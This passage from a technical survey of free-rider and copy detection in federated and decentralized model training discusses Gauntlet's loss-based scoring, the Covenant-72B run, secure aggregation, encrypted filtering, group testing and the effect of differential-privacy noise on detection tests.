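   LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

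Here θ is the shared model and D is the text. The formula subtracts Δ because participants upload updates with the sign reversed. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training, which makes the scores less noisy.

3. It records +1 if the improvement is larger on the assigned text and −1 if it is larger on the random text, then updates a running average:

   μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign[LossScore(Δ, D_assigned) − LossScore(Δ, D_random)]

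4. It ranks the chosen participants by their improvement on random text and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players.
5. It multiplies each participant's rating by μ to get its final score.

An honest participant has trained on its assigned text, so its update should usually reduce the loss more on that text than on the random text. If this happens in 80% of evaluations, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update was trained on the victim's text, not on the copier's assigned text or the random text, so +1 and −1 are equally likely and μ tends towards 0. The copier may receive a high rating in step 4, but multiplying it by a number near 0 removes the benefit.

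The same argument applies to random noise and delta-weight updates, since neither depends on the text assigned for the current round. A zero update changes neither loss, so it contributes 0 to the average. In principle, this test handles several kinds of fake update that pass distance or projection filters.

The running average takes time to separate honest participants from copiers. With γ = 0.9, chance alone moves a copier's μ by about 0.23 in either direction. With γ = 0.99, this falls to 0.07, but the average takes 69 evaluations instead of seven to move halfway to a new level.

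Gauntlet also runs checks that need less computation on more participants. It looks for late, missing or badly formatted uploads, and compares a few of each participant's model parameters with the validator's to estimate how many steps behind the participant is. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value. These checks address participants that get a good rating and then switch off their machines, a form of free-riding that Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* describes.

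Payments depend on the square of the difference between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the group. If the lowest score is 0, one participant with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten participants with scores of 1 combined. This discourages people from splitting their computing power among many weak identities, but not from submitting one strong update several times, which Gauntlet relies on the assigned text to prevent.

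### What the live run showed

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator evaluated five participants, and the system combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight.

According to Learn Bittensor, about 200 GPUs took part and a round lasted 84 seconds. If each GPU belonged to a separate participant, the validator would have evaluated each participant about once every 40 rounds, or about once an hour. Seven evaluations, enough to move μ halfway with γ = 0.9, would have taken more than six hours.

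The finished model performed about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the finished model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. The two may have been trained on different amounts of data, since the open run processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) and the conventional run processed 120 billion.

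These results show that open training can produce a competent model, but they are weak evidence about copying, because training can succeed even if some of the 15 combined updates are duplicates. Lidin and colleagues did not report how many participants tried to copy, how many the test caught, or how μ differed between honest participants and copiers. Their controlled simulation did not include a copier. It had a normal participant, one that trained on twice as much data, and one that was three rounds behind, and the ratings distinguished all three.

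Participants did attack the system in other ways. Learn Bittensor reports that someone disrupted the whole network on Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values, and that developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Gauntlet now scales every update to the same length before combining them, so a single participant cannot dominate the aggregate with large values.

### Larger runs and other checks

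*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later used Gauntlet in a much larger run, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. As of March 2026, this was the largest collaborative training run over the internet. At least 70 participants contributed, each expected to have at least eight high-end GPUs. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B.

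An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It filtered out submissions that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but Lidin and colleagues did not count the copies. The system also used at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept more participants active than it needed, so the average of 7.5 unused updates per round is not an estimate of cheating.

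The copying test may have been weaker in this run because participants' assigned data could overlap. If a copier's text includes some of the victim's, the copied update lowers the loss more on the copier's text than on random text, and μ rises above 0.

The project's software also appears to compare uploads directly. A code change by the developer joellidin (2026), *revert/TP*, includes tests for overlap between participants' "indices" and mentions a penalty for it. The indices are probably the positions of the values each participant sends. In Covenant-72B, participants sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Two random selections of that size would share one position on average, while exact copies would share all 64. Honest participants would share more than one because some parameters need large changes whatever text they are trained on, so the penalty needs a threshold.

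Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, check participants' training directly. Each participant trains some of the model's layers. A validator picks a participant at random, reruns part of its training and compares the results by cosine similarity. Participants don't know when the validator is checking, so they can't behave well only at those times. This is stronger evidence of training than a loss score, but the validator has to repeat the computation, and participants can't use better training methods of their own. Quinque and colleagues also proposed a loss-based score, but they demonstrated it only on a toy model and left it out of the first release.

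Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of copying or evasion in these runs. Participants do look for loopholes. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that they "broke" the first version of a later contest by the Covenant team within a day, but they did this by exploiting a reward system, not by copying updates.

### Doing just enough to pass

Gauntlet's running average records only which improvement is larger, not by how much. A copier could therefore take a good update and add a small amount of training on its own assigned text. Suppose this makes the improvement larger on the assigned text in 65% of evaluations. The copier's μ is then 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an honest participant. If both have the same rating and the lowest score is 0, the copier earns a quarter of the honest participant's payment. That is profitable if the extra training costs less than a quarter of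 the full amount.

Someone with two identities could also train one update on both sets of assigned text and submit it twice. Each submission would lower the loss on the text assigned to its identity, so both could pass. This person has trained on all the assigned text, but the second submission adds nothing new. Comparing uploads directly would expose exact duplicates but might miss disguised ones.

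### Test data and rare clients

Loss-based scores can penalise rare data as well as undervalue it. Suppose text in a rare language makes up 0.1% of the test data, and an update lowers the loss on that text by 0.5 but raises it by 0.001 on everything else. The change on the rare language lowers the average loss by 0.0005, but the change on the other text raises it by almost 0.001, so the update gets a negative score even though it greatly improves the model for speakers of that language.

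Small random test sets make loss scores noisy. Lidin and colleagues found that the same participant's score varied greatly from one round to the next, so Gauntlet uses rankings and averages over time. Averaging also makes it slower to respond when a participant's behaviour changes.

The larger obstacle to using Gauntlet in ordinary federated learning is that its validator must have access to everyone's training data. That works for public web text, but a hospital cannot give its patient records to a validator. A server could instead give each client its own set of canaries like FRIDA's, so a copied update would fail the test.

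Permanent private datasets would cause a further problem, even if a trusted party could run the test. If one hospital's records are easier to predict than average, any good update might lower the loss more on those records than on random ones. That hospital could copy updates indefinitely and keep a high μ. Gauntlet avoids this by assigning new text at random each round, so easy and hard assignments balance out.

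### How stable the scores are

Pejo and colleagues tested whether contribution scores depend on how the server combines updates. They trained five clients on CIFAR-10, repeated each experiment ten times, and compared two scores. One estimates Shapley values from the loss on validation data, and the other uses the cosine similarity between each client's update and the aggregate. They scaled both so that the five clients' scores add up to 1, so the average is 0.2.

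In one experiment, the first client had correct labels, the last had completely random labels, and the other three were in between.

| Rule | Loss-based, correct labels | Loss-based, random labels | Cosine, correct labels | Cosine, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| FedProx | 0.182 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
| FedNova | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.173 |
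| Krum | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Zeno | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.170 |

(FedProx keeps local models close to the shared one during training, and FedNova corrects for different amounts of local training.)

The loss-based score could not reliably distinguish correct labels from random ones under any rule. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.025 to 0.098, larger than most of the differences in the table. The cosine score worked under every rule except Krum, where it gave a higher score to the client with random labels. Krum's aggregate is a single client's update, so under Krum the cosine score mainly measures how similar an update is to the selected one.

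Pejo and colleagues conclude that the aggregation rule substantially distorts contribution scores. The result for Krum supports this, but much of the other evidence is weaker. When the clients had very different data, the client with 51% of the examples had the lowest loss-based score under federated averaging (0.187) and the highest under FedProx (0.215). This difference was not statistically significant, so the loss-based results are better evidence of noise than of an effect of the rule. Some differences in the cosine score between federated averaging, FedProx and FedNova were significant, but the averages in that experiment differed by at most 0.001.

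They also tested deliberate manipulation. The attacker knew the server's validation data and saw the other clients' updates before sending its own. To raise its score, it optimised its update directly on the validation data. On the Adult census records, with the attack repeated over several rounds, its scores changed by the following amounts:

| Score | Average change, IID | Average change, non-IID |
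|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2,120% | 3,862% |
| Estimated Shapley value | 236% | 39% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the original scores were close to 0. Pejo and colleagues argue that the attacker deserves its higher score because its update also lowers the loss. But once a client has trained on the validation data, a lower loss on that data no longer shows that the model will do better on new examples.

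In a second attack, the attacker tried to lower a rival's score and needed only 1% to 3% of the validation data. The attack had little effect on the Adult dataset with IID data, but with non-IID data it changed the rival's leave-one-out value by an average of 263%. The attacker's own score fell even more than the rival's, and repeating the attack increased the shared model's loss so much that simple monitoring would reveal the attack.

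Both attacks need more knowledge than an ordinary client has. A server can make them harder by keeping its validation data secret and changing it often. Gauntlet uses new random text for its ratings, so participants cannot train on one fixed test set. But its updates are public, so an attacker can see some other participants' updates before the upload window closes.

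## Judging updates that encryption or noise hides

Gauntlet can score individual updates because anyone can read them. Hospitals usually want their updates hidden, since whoever runs the server can often reconstruct training examples from them. Two common protections, secure aggregation and differential privacy, also make free-riders harder to detect. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, and differential privacy adds noise to them.

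### How masks hide an update

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed hiding updates with random masks that cancel in the sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One client adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them. The results wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random.

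Suppose clients A, B and C have the one-parameter updates 3, 5 and 0, and numbers wrap around at 100.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +62 (shared with B), +17 (shared with C) | 82 |
| B | 5 | −62 (shared with A), +45 (shared with C) | 88 |
| C | 0 | −17 (shared with A), −45 (shared with B) | 38 |

The server adds 82, 88 and 38 to get 208, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum. It cannot tell from the 38 that C's update was zero.

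If client A drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other shares of their secrets in advance, so that enough surviving clients can help the server remove A's masks. But if A was only late, the server could use the same information to unmask A's upload. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client prevents this by adding a second, private mask. Honest clients help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any given client.

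According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the secure aggregation protocol less than doubles communication and works even if a third of the devices drop out. It remains secure against an attacker who controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

The server still knows the old and new shared models, so it can measure the length of the aggregate and its effect on the loss. For individual clients, it can no longer compute:

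- norms, which reveal zero updates
- distances and cosine similarities, which Krum and copy detectors need
- projection scores, residuals and spectral entropy
- effects on the loss, or the results of FRIDA's tests

Masking makes copying harder because an intercepted upload is useless to the copier. But one party can still submit the same update through several Sybil clients, and the server cannot see that the uploads match.

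Free-riders also weaken the honest clients' privacy. If B had sent 0 as well, the sum would have been A's update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which a malicious server creates this situation by designing the shared model so that the other clients' updates are zero at chosen parameters.

### Letting clients do the measuring

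Each client knows its own update, so it can compute two models that the server cannot: the old model plus its update, and the new model minus its update. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to score clients on a shared test set. A client could lie about its own results, so the paper's Everybody-Else score relies only on what the other clients report. Each client measures how much value the rest of the group adds, and the score divides that value equally among them.

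With nine clients and four image datasets, the Everybody-Else ranking had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with a Shapley-based ranking, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. But Everybody-Else gives credit even to a client that contributes nothing. In an example by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, three clients add 0, 1 and 2 to the value of any group and receive scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

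The problem gets worse with more clients. If nine clients each add 1 and a tenth client adds nothing, the formula gives the nine 0.901 each and the free-rider 0.889. The ranking is right, but payments proportional to the scores would be almost equal. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this because they expect free-riders to send noise instead of zeros. They tested the score on clients with wrong labels, not on free-riders.

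### Running the filter on encrypted updates

The server can also run an ordinary filter without decrypting the updates. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, do this with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The system needs at least two servers, and at least one must be honest. For Krum, it works as follows:

1. The servers jointly create an encryption key and an encrypted random number r. No server can decrypt anything alone, and none of them knows r.
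2. Each client splits its update into one part per server, encrypts the parts and multiplies them by r.
3. Each server computes the squared differences between clients' encrypted parts.
4. The servers decrypt these results together and check each other's work. An honest server stops the process if a check fails.
5. Every squared distance is now r² times too large, but their order is unchanged, so Krum selects the same client as usual.

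The cost depends heavily on the filter. With two servers and a small model of 100,000 parameters, the communication per round was:

| Clients | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.26 GB | 2.3 GB | 13 GB |
| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.53 GB | 5.9 GB | 26 GB |

If communication grows in proportion to the model's size, Krum with 100 clients and ResNet18 would need about 1.5 terabytes per round. The norm check uses few resources and is the most useful check against zero updates, because multiplying zero by r still gives zero. Encrypted Krum would still favour a zero update whenever ordinary Krum does.

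Kasyap and colleagues base the system's security on the standard assumptions that the Ring-LWE and discrete logarithm problems are hard. However, the checks in step 4 may leak more than the encryption does. For each entry u of its update, a client publishes the number gᵘ, where g is public. Recovering u would be hard if u could take a huge number of values, but an update's entries have limited precision, so anyone could try the possible values. An entry of 0 always gives g⁰ = 1, so anyone could recognize an update of all zeros.

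The decrypted distances also show which clients resemble each other. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern about an earlier system that uses secret sharing to give a single server the distances for Multi-Krum. Two hospitals might not want a server to learn that their patients are alike. But this information is valuable for detection, because a server with both the distances and the norms can reconstruct the matrix G and run all the tests based on it.

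### Judging small groups

A compromise that uses fewer resources is to show the server the sums of small groups of updates, but one client has little effect on a group's sum. If honest updates have an average length of 1 along a shared direction and one of ten clients sends zeros, the group's mean along that direction falls only to 0.9.

The next table applies when each honest update varies randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently in each round. The last column shows how many rounds the server must average before the drop is three times the remaining variation.

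| Group size | Drop caused by one zero update | Normal variation of the mean | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 9 |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 23 |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 225 |

Even this is optimistic, because the server needs an accurate value for what the mean would be without the free-rider. If a group has a low mean because its data are unusual, averaging over more rounds will not distinguish it from a group with a free-rider.

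Xhemrishi and colleagues use overlapping groups to identify individual clients. Suppose one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and another contains 2, 3 and 5. If both groups look bad, client 2 is the most likely culprit. If only the first looks bad, client 2 is probably honest and the suspects are 1 and 4. The server must choose the groups carefully, because having the sums for both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} would reveal client 3's update by subtraction.

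The experiments placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, arranged so that no combination of the groups' summed updates isolates fewer than four clients. The server evaluates each group's model on 100 labelled examples and finds the first principal component of the groups' last layers. It then clusters the groups by these two values, treats the cluster with the best results as clean, and works out which clients were probably malicious. A test round needs about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation, but the experiments needed only one.

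In one test on CIFAR-10, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer:

| Defence | Horses mistaken for deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Geometric median with secure aggregation | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, milder version | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, stricter version | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Removing exactly the five attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The stricter version worked well against the attack but removed honest clients. On non-IID images of skin lesions with five attackers, it reduced accuracy to 54.9%, from 60.3% without a defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues did not test free-riders. A zero update might be harder to detect than false labels because it shortens the group's update without pushing the model in a wrong direction.

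Other methods use groups that do not overlap. *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021) calculates Shapley values for groups instead of individuals, so within one round it cannot distinguish a free-rider from the honest clients in its group. In *CQSA*, Nath and Kasyap (2026) propose using entangled quantum states to sum the updates in random clusters of four or five clients, then applying filters such as Krum to the sums. They acknowledge that this cannot identify an individual attacker, and they did not simulate training under attack. If 20% of clients are malicious, only about a third of random clusters of five contain no attacker, so a filter that expects most inputs to be honest could easily fail.

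Reshuffling the groups helps to identify a persistent free-rider, but it also reveals more about every client. Suppose A, B and C from the first example keep sending 3, 5 and 0, and over three rounds the server sees a sum of 8 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. It can then calculate A's update as (8 + 3 − 5) / 2 = 3. Real updates change between rounds, but *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows that a server can reconstruct individual updates from many rounds of sums if it knows how often each client took part.

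### Separating names from updates

Recasens and colleagues suggest a two-server design for FRIDA that hides who sent each update but not the update itself. In every round, the first server strips the names from all the updates, shuffles the updates and sends them to the second server. This adds no work for the clients, but for 100 clients and ResNet18, the first server must send about 4.5 gigabytes per round at four bytes per entry.

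The second server can run any test that needs only the current round, and it can leave a fake update out of the aggregate without knowing who sent it. Tests that compare a client's update with its past ones need a permanent pseudonym, which makes the client easier to recognise. An update's content may also reveal its sender, for example if only one hospital treats a certain disease. The server still sees complete updates, so it may be able to reconstruct patient data even without knowing which hospital the data came from.

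### What a proof of participation proves

Clients may want to prove later that they helped to train a model, for example to claim a share of its revenue. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoP*, provide such a proof without revealing the client's identity:

1. The clients train the model using secure aggregation.
2. Each client that is still online signs the new shared model with its own part of a signing key. If enough clients sign, the server combines their signatures into one.
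3. The server gives these clients the combined signature and a secret key.
4. To prove participation, a client shows the signature to the company that holds the model and demonstrates that it knows the secret key, without revealing the key.

This added 0.97 seconds to each round, and a proof took 0.06 seconds. The scheme assumes that the server and the company follow the protocol, and that there are too few malicious clients to produce a signature themselves. The prototype also relies on a trusted party to hand out the keys, although the clients could generate them jointly.

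The proof shows that someone holds the credentials the server gave to that round's participants, but not that they trained anything. In the masking example, C would receive the same signature and secret key as A and B, despite sending a zero update. Because all participants get the same credentials, a participant could also pass them on to an outsider.

Kasyap and colleagues mention ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL, which make clients prove that their hidden updates meet certain limits, for example on length. A maximum length stops a poisoner from sending a huge update, but a zero update satisfies it. A minimum length would exclude zeros, but a free-rider could still meet it with random noise. Even a cryptographic proof that a client ran the whole training program would not show that its data was real or useful.

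### What privacy noise does to the measurements

With differential privacy, adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability of failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The factor is about 7 for ε = 2 and about 8,100 for ε = 9. The client or the server provides this guarantee by limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise. If clients trust the server, it can inspect the updates first and add noise only to the aggregate, so the noise does not affect detection. With local differential privacy, clients add the noise before they send anything.

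Noise that is tiny in each parameter can be large overall. If a model has 1,663,370 parameters and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise vector has a length of about 1.3. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and residual 0.6, and honest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Noise of length r is almost at right angles to everything else, so it changes the norm to √(1 + r²), the cosine similarity to 0.5/(1 + r²) and the residual to √(0.36 + r²).

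| Noise length (r) | Norm of honest update | Norm of zero update with the same noise | Cosine similarity of honest pairs | Residual of honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 10 | 0.005 | 10.02 |

The residual uses principal components that the server computed in advance. If the server instead computes the components from the noisy updates, the noise distorts them too.

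At r = 10, the honest update is only 0.5% longer than the disguised zero update. In a large model, the length of random noise varies so little that a server might still notice this, but the free-rider could add 0.5% more noise. Noise hides delta-weight updates even better. A disguised one consists of the shared direction plus random noise. An honest update also contains what the client learned from its own data, but enough privacy noise hides that part, so the two look much the same.

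However, copies become easier to detect if the copier sees only the noisy update, because it copies the victim's noise too. Even if the copier adds fresh noise of length 10, its update has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the victim's, compared with 0.005 between honest clients' updates. The privacy noise then acts like the secret sequences that lazy-client detectors add on purpose.

Recasens and colleagues measured how local noise affects FRIDA. Eight clients with IID data from CIFAR-10 trained a network with 62 million parameters, and one of them sent length-matched delta-weight updates. The table shows the F1 scores alongside noise-free results from a similar experiment.

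| Test | No noise | ε = 9 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Flagging all eight clients in every round would give an F1 score of 0.22, so the loss and cosine tests had become useless even at the weakest privacy level. The cosine test may have flagged nearly every client, since it flags any client whose update shows no sign of the canaries.

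The consistency and diversity tests held up better. Recasens and colleagues attribute this to the tests measuring broad properties of a client's data rather than traces of single examples. The tests also use only the last layer, which probably helps because far fewer parameters contribute noise there.

They recommend these two tests whenever clients use local differential privacy, but the diversity test is unreliable against some kinds of fake updates. Its score against ordinary delta-weight updates fell from 0.78 without noise to between 0.16 and 0.39 with noise. The consistency test's score against the same updates fell from 0.84 to about 0.6.
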